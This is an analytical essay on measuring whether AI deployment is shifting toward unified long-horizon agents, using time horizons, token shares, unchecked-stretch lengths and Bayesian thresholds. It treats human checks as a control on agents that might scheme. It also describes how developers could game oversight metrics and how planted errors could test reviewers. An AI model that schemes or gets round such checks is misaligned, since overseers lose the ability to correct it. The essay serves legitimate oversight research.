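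Outside reviewers can also catch errors and weak evidence in a developer's report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about what the model could do. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

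Privileged review also has weaknesses. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and they have to trust that this pressure did not soften the result.

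The assessment covered the speed of research, not whether deployed agents are becoming more unified. A similar review could address that question, probably with fewer redactions. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds information that could help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The length of customers' agent runs seems less sensitive, and Anthropic has already voluntarily published some figures on it.

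### A minimal quarterly record

An outsider could keep a reasonable record of four readings with a few days' work each quarter. The first is METR's latest 50% time horizon, with its confidence interval and the name of the task collection. The task collection is likely to change again because, as Kinniment and colleagues state in their title, capabilities are getting harder to measure. Readings from different collections need separate lines on a chart.

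The second reading is the commit ratio in a fixed list of public projects and in a fresh sample. The third is agents' share of OpenRouter tokens, with output tokens listed separately wherever OpenRouter provides them. Both show how common agents are. A change in commit labels could distort the GitHub ratio, and one heavy account could distort the OpenRouter share, but neither problem would affect the other measure.

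The fourth is a set of facts from the documentation of about ten widely used products: whether the agent keeps notes between sessions by default, whether it can start helpers and revise their plan, which actions need a person's approval, and whether an event can start the agent without a person. Saving a copy of each page would let an outsider check later whether the product changed or only its description. Securities filings are worth reading when they appear, but they don't yet separate agents from other uses well enough to belong in the minimum set.

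None of the four measures shows how much work an agent does before a person looks at it. The most useful addition would be a quarterly table from each large developer that breaks down delegated tasks by size and by the longest stretch the agent worked without a human check. The table should cover a random sample of tasks from the developer's own products, where the developer can link sessions, and should count work by helper agents and in later sessions as part of the same task. If the developer changed a definition, it would need to recalculate the earlier quarters. An evaluator with access like METR's could check the sample without publishing anyone's logs.

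## What readings would count against a shift?

A quarterly record is weak evidence for or against a shift unless its readers decide beforehand which results would change their minds. Otherwise, someone who already expects unified agents can read almost any figure as support, attributing longer turns to bigger jobs and shorter ones to faster agents.

The claim being tested is that as models become able to do longer tasks, companies give a growing share of those tasks to unified long-horizon agents. The rival claim is that companies keep dividing the work among bounded components, with people or fixed code between them. A reading counts against a shift only if it is more likely under the rival claim than under the first.

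### How far one reading should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a reading should change someone's opinion. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading with a shift ÷ chance of the reading without one)

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 70 percent chance that companies are shifting, or odds of 7 to 3. Logs then show that agents on long jobs never go far without a human check. This person had put the chance of that result at 20 percent if companies were shifting and 60 percent if they weren't, so it is three times as likely without a shift. The odds of a shift fall to 7 to 9, or about 44 percent.

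The same logs show that the average unchecked stretch is also short. That adds no evidence, because an average can't exceed the longest stretch, which was already known to be short. Someone who counted it as equally strong new evidence would multiply the odds by one third again, get 7 to 27, and wrongly put the chance of a shift at about 21 percent.

Most pairs of measures overlap only partly. Even after accounting for the logs, a survey of developers at other companies might be 1.5 times as likely to find close supervision if there is no shift as if there is one. That finding would lower the odds of a shift from 7:9 to 7:13.5, a probability of 34 percent.

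Under these numbers, the opposite result would have supported a shift. Long unchecked stretches were 80 percent likely with a shift and 40 percent likely without one, so finding them would have raised the odds of a shift to 14 to 3, a probability of about 82 percent. The measure is a test only for someone whose estimate would change with the result.

### How planners and forecasters set tests

Assumption-based planning, the source of the term "signpost", includes a procedure for choosing what to watch. Dewar and others at the research organisation RAND described it in a 1993 report for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them). Mind Tools gives the example of planning for a specific date, where the date could be a very vulnerable assumption. In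 Dewar's scheme, planners then choose signposts for these assumptions, along with shaping actions to influence whether they hold and hedging actions in case they fail.

A group that studies scheming by unified agents bases its plans on the assumption that companies will deploy such agents. That assumption could fail because cheap, well-checked pipelines might meet most customers' needs. The group could try to influence what companies deploy by persuading them to keep human checks between stages of important work. It could also hedge by spending part of its budget on risks that don't depend on how companies arrange their systems.

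Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon is an example of a test fixed in advance. It started from the established trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and allowed for faster growth. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, so anyone could see which results would surprise Cotra.

A single reading can also be too imprecise to test a forecast. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contained Cotra's whole forecast range of 15 to 40 hours, so that measurement couldn't distinguish a slow year from a fast one. METR then changed its tasks before the year ended. A good test specifies the task collection and what happens if the evaluator replaces it.

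A missed threshold can be as informative as one that is met. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024. The post states the threshold alongside the result, so it is a less convincing test than Cotra's dated forecast.

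Predictions about how people use agents tend to be vaguer than these two forecasts of what models can do. In its February study, Anthropic expected agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become increasingly common, and the rate at which users interrupt Claude Code to level off eventually. It set no date or threshold for either, so even a tiny increase in risky, autonomous use would confirm the first prediction.

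In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it said it had reached the goal according to its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate or limit on human help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. A reader who expected an intern to finish a day's work alone could reasonably say that OpenAI had missed the goal.

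### Readings and thresholds for the coming year

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. Rows that describe a change compare the last quarter of 2027 with the last quarter of 2026, using the same definitions and group of products. The rows on human checks, memory and structure use levels at the end of 2027, because nobody has published a starting figure. Results between the two thresholds do not change the odds.

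| Measure | Reading for a shift | Reading against a shift | Uninformative reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark time horizon, on one task collection | Grows at least threefold (weak) | Grows less than twofold (weak) | A record on a new task collection | Kinniment and colleagues: up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months |
| Working time: requests for tasks of over eight human hours, as a share of all requests | Share at least doubles | Share falls or grows by less than a fifth | The median turn gets shorter | Share unpublished. Johnston and colleagues: 25.6% of individual Codex users sent at least one in May 2026 |
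| Human checks: longest unchecked stretch in jobs of over eight human hours | At least half of the typical job | At most a fifth of the typical job | People approve fewer single actions | Length unpublished. eWeek: over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention |
| Agents' share of output tokens, with fixed pipelines counted separately | Rises by 20 points | Falls by 20 points while pipelines gain | More agents, or more people using them | Johnston and colleagues: 63.3% at organisations outside OpenAI, pipelines left out |
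| Memory: jobs of several sessions in which the agent resumes its own plan | At least half | Fewer than one in ten | A product turns memory on by default | Unpublished. Johnston and colleagues: 26.6% of Codex users used a skill in one week |
| Structure: long jobs in which an AI holds the whole goal and can change the plan | At least half | At most a quarter | More helpers per job | No representative figure. Pan and colleagues found preset sequences at 16 of 20 teams in 2025 |

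The horizon thresholds come from METR's past trends. On its first task collection, METR (2026) estimated a long-run doubling time of between 162 and 223 days. Even at 223 days, horizons grow about threefold in a year, so less than twofold growth in a year would be a clear break with the trend since 2019. The thresholds should apply to a line fitted through several models, because ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the level of any one horizon.

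Both horizon readings are weak evidence, because better models help pipelines as well as unified agents. Growth in horizons could also partly reflect how the scale is built. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of short tasks in which longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If a similar range exists beyond 30 hours, horizons could triple there without much real improvement. They recommend reading horizons alongside a plot of how hard each task is for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

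For delegated tasks, the table uses the share of requests because the share of users rises whenever people send more requests. A change of less than a fifth could come from a classifier that puts some seven-hour tasks on the wrong side of the threshold. Requiring the share to double is modest, since Johnston and colleagues' figures implied a much larger increase between December and May. A doubling would show that people delegate longer work, but that work could still go to a modular system.

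The thresholds for human checks separate the three arrangements of the billing migration. The pipeline's longest unchecked stretch was 100 minutes out of ten hours, or 17 percent of the job, compared with 67 percent for the single agent and 89 percent for the lead agent with its helpers. Because the stretch is measured as a share of the job, a faster model doesn't change the result. But a fifth of a very large job is still a lot of work, so the size of the job should appear beside the share.

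OpenAI's intervention figure fits neither threshold. A single check still leaves an unchecked stretch at least half as long as the job, and reducing the longest stretch to a fifth of the job takes at least four well-spaced checks. Most of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks may therefore still have included long unchecked stretches.

A more efficient model could bring token share close to the 20-point threshold without any change in what people delegate. If a new model halved the tokens that agents need for the same tasks, a 63.3 percent share would fall to about 46 percent, a drop of 17 points. A company would also have to add its API traffic, counting pipelines separately from agents, before this row could be evidence for or against a shift.

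For memory, a share of half means that resuming an earlier plan has become the normal way to do a long job. The lower threshold allows for classifier error, because a classifier that mislabels one job in twenty could give a reading of about 5 percent when the true figure is zero. For structure, a random sample of 100 long jobs would have a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to distinguish a quarter from a half. Pan and colleagues' interviews covered only 20 cases. Even a random sample of that size that found four such systems would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent.

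### Why one flat or falling measure is not enough

If METR's time horizons stopped growing, that would count only slightly against a shift. Today's models can already finish many jobs that companies still do in stages, so deployment could become more unified for some time without better models. If the halt had a 15 percent chance of happening with a shift and a 20 percent chance without one, odds of 7 to 3 in favor of a shift would become 7 to 4, and the estimate would fall from 70 to 64 percent.

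A plateau may also come from the limits of the test. METR had no reliable readings above 16 hours between May and November 2026, so a chart limited to reliable readings would have looked flat for those six months. METR introduced harder tasks in November, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. A later plateau might therefore reflect poor estimates for the longest tasks.

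The median turn length can fall while long-horizon work increases. An engineer might start 60 turns a week, 59 of them quick questions that take the agent 45 seconds each and one a ten-hour migration. If a faster model then answers the questions in 25 seconds and the engineer starts a second migration every week, the median falls from 45 to 25 seconds although the engineer delegates twice as much long work. Total hours of use are also a poor measure of long-horizon work. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's June study, but they could spend those hours on hundreds of small requests or on two large jobs.

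A rising number of agents also fits both claims. A lead agent that starts forty helpers adds forty agents to the count, and so does a company that sets up forty separate agents to sort its emails.

### The joint counter-signpost

The best evidence against a shift would be four readings that all hold at the same time for at least a year. Time horizons would keep growing at least threefold a year, but people would still check long jobs before an agent had done more than a fifth of the work. Few agents would resume their own plans from earlier sessions, and at least three-quarters of the added work would go to bounded components.

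In the billing example, the best models would have a horizon of about 270 hours by the end of 2027 if growth continued at its current pace. A single agent would then have about a two-in-three chance of completing each migration. If the company had ten more databases to migrate and ran its pipeline ten times, with engineers still checking every stage and no notes carried from one call to the next, it would be doing far more AI work in the old way. It could no longer explain that choice by saying that agents almost always fail at such jobs.

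"Added work" is best counted in the hours that skilled people would have needed to do it. Suppose AI does 100,000 hours of such work in one year, 30,000 of them through unified agents, and 200,000 hours the next year, 40,000 of them through unified agents. The work done through unified agents grows by a third, but it makes up only a tenth of the added work, and its share of the total falls from 30 to 20 percent.

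The pattern includes growing horizons because the other three readings are weaker evidence against a shift when horizons have stalled. Companies that would like to use unified agents may then be waiting for better models. While horizons grow, the three readings might have a 5 percent chance of appearing together if companies are shifting and a 30 percent chance if they are not. Seeing them would change odds of 7 to 3 in favor of a shift to 7 to 18, or a probability of 28 percent. If horizons have stalled, the chances might be 30 and 45 percent, and the same readings would lower the probability only to 61 percent.

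These calculations assign a single probability to the whole combination because its parts are not independent. A pipeline with engineers between its stages produces short unchecked stretches, local memory and bounded work together. Treating the three as independent, each three times as likely without a shift, would put the odds of a shift at 7 to 81, or 8 percent, which is much too low.

Benchmark scores can improve while models remain unreliable at companies' real work, and engineers would then check often because they had to. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and Faisal reports that by Naam's figures it has roughly tripled since June. The pattern therefore counts against a shift only if agents are also improving at real delegated work.

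OpenAI's internal data suggest that agents' time horizons are growing on the tasks its staff delegate. If METR's formula applies to those tasks, with β at 0.6, the rise in success rates that EconoTimes reported for March to October 2026 corresponds to a horizon that doubles every three to four months. This is close to METR's pace, although the horizon itself is far shorter. Naam's slower estimate uses 80% success and a shorter period, from June to October. Neither estimate allows for OpenAI's staff choosing different tasks as they learn what agents do well.

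The joint pattern could arise if models became excellent at checkable work but stayed poor at deciding what to do. One METR task asks models to design evaluations. It has not yet produced one that METR could use, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and that every model was clearly below it a year earlier. If that progress stopped, companies would have a good reason to keep people in charge of the plan and give AI the parts. If it continued and companies still kept people in charge of the plan, it would be harder to attribute the pattern to the models' limits.

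### Objections to judging a shift from deployment

Low autonomy may simply reflect slow adoption. Johnston and colleagues compare agents to electric power in factories. Many factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors, a change that took decades to spread. A company that inserts AI into its existing approval steps may be at a similar stage, with a system that looks modular mainly because its old procedures were modular.

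This objection is strong. If half of all possible shifts are slow, and the joint pattern has a 25 percent chance of appearing in the first year of a slow shift and a 5 percent chance in the first year of any other, its overall chance given a shift is 15 percent. Its chance without a shift is 30 percent, so seeing the pattern lowers the estimated probability of a shift from 70 to 54 percent, rather than to 28 percent.

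Looking separately at companies that have used agents heavily for at least a year would keep a growing number of new users from hiding a shift among the rest. If experienced companies with access to the newest models still divide long jobs into checked parts, slow adoption becomes a poor explanation for the lack of a shift. Johnston and colleagues also expect agents to spread faster than electric power did, because trying a new way of working costs much less than rebuilding a factory. Even so, a year of the joint pattern would be stronger evidence about the next few years than about the next twenty.

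Companies that develop AI may also use it very differently from their customers. OpenAI's staff ran far more agents at once than outside users did, and an AI that helps build its successors could do more harm by scheming than one that migrates a billing database. A reading from public products can't rule out a shift inside these companies, so the table should report their results separately rather than average them with the public ones.

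Use inside AI companies might give early warning of a shift toward unified agents elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues found that the balance between Codex and ChatGPT at outside organisations in June 2026 was similar to the balance inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025. That lag of roughly six to eleven months may not hold for other measures, because OpenAI's staff are such unusual users. OpenAI also said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. By that account, people held the overall goal even where agents did much of the work.

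Outsiders would struggle to confirm this. When METR examined Anthropic's records on the speed of its research, it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. A review of internal deployment would probably face the same difficulty. Without internal data, the estimate for AI companies should not change, however clear the public readings become.

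Developers could also game published measures. A developer could make its agent ask a trivial question every ten minutes to appear cautious, which would shorten the longest unchecked stretch without improving oversight. To appear advanced, a developer could count every automated email reply as the work of an agent.

An evaluator could test human checks by planting errors in a sample of jobs, and count a type of check only if people catch a reasonable share of the errors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that this is feasible, and its testers' low refusal rate shows why it is necessary. The joint pattern is also harder to fake than a single figure, because a company would have to misdescribe its products in several ways or actually build them from bounded parts, which would be a real change in deployment. Comparable figures from several companies would make an outlier easier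 to spot, and Naam wants developers to compete on publishing such data.

Parts built from one broadly trained model may all have the same long-range goal, so modular deployment is weak evidence about whether the model has such a goal. Finding that out would require testing the model itself. Modular deployment is better evidence about how far the model could act on the goal if it had one.
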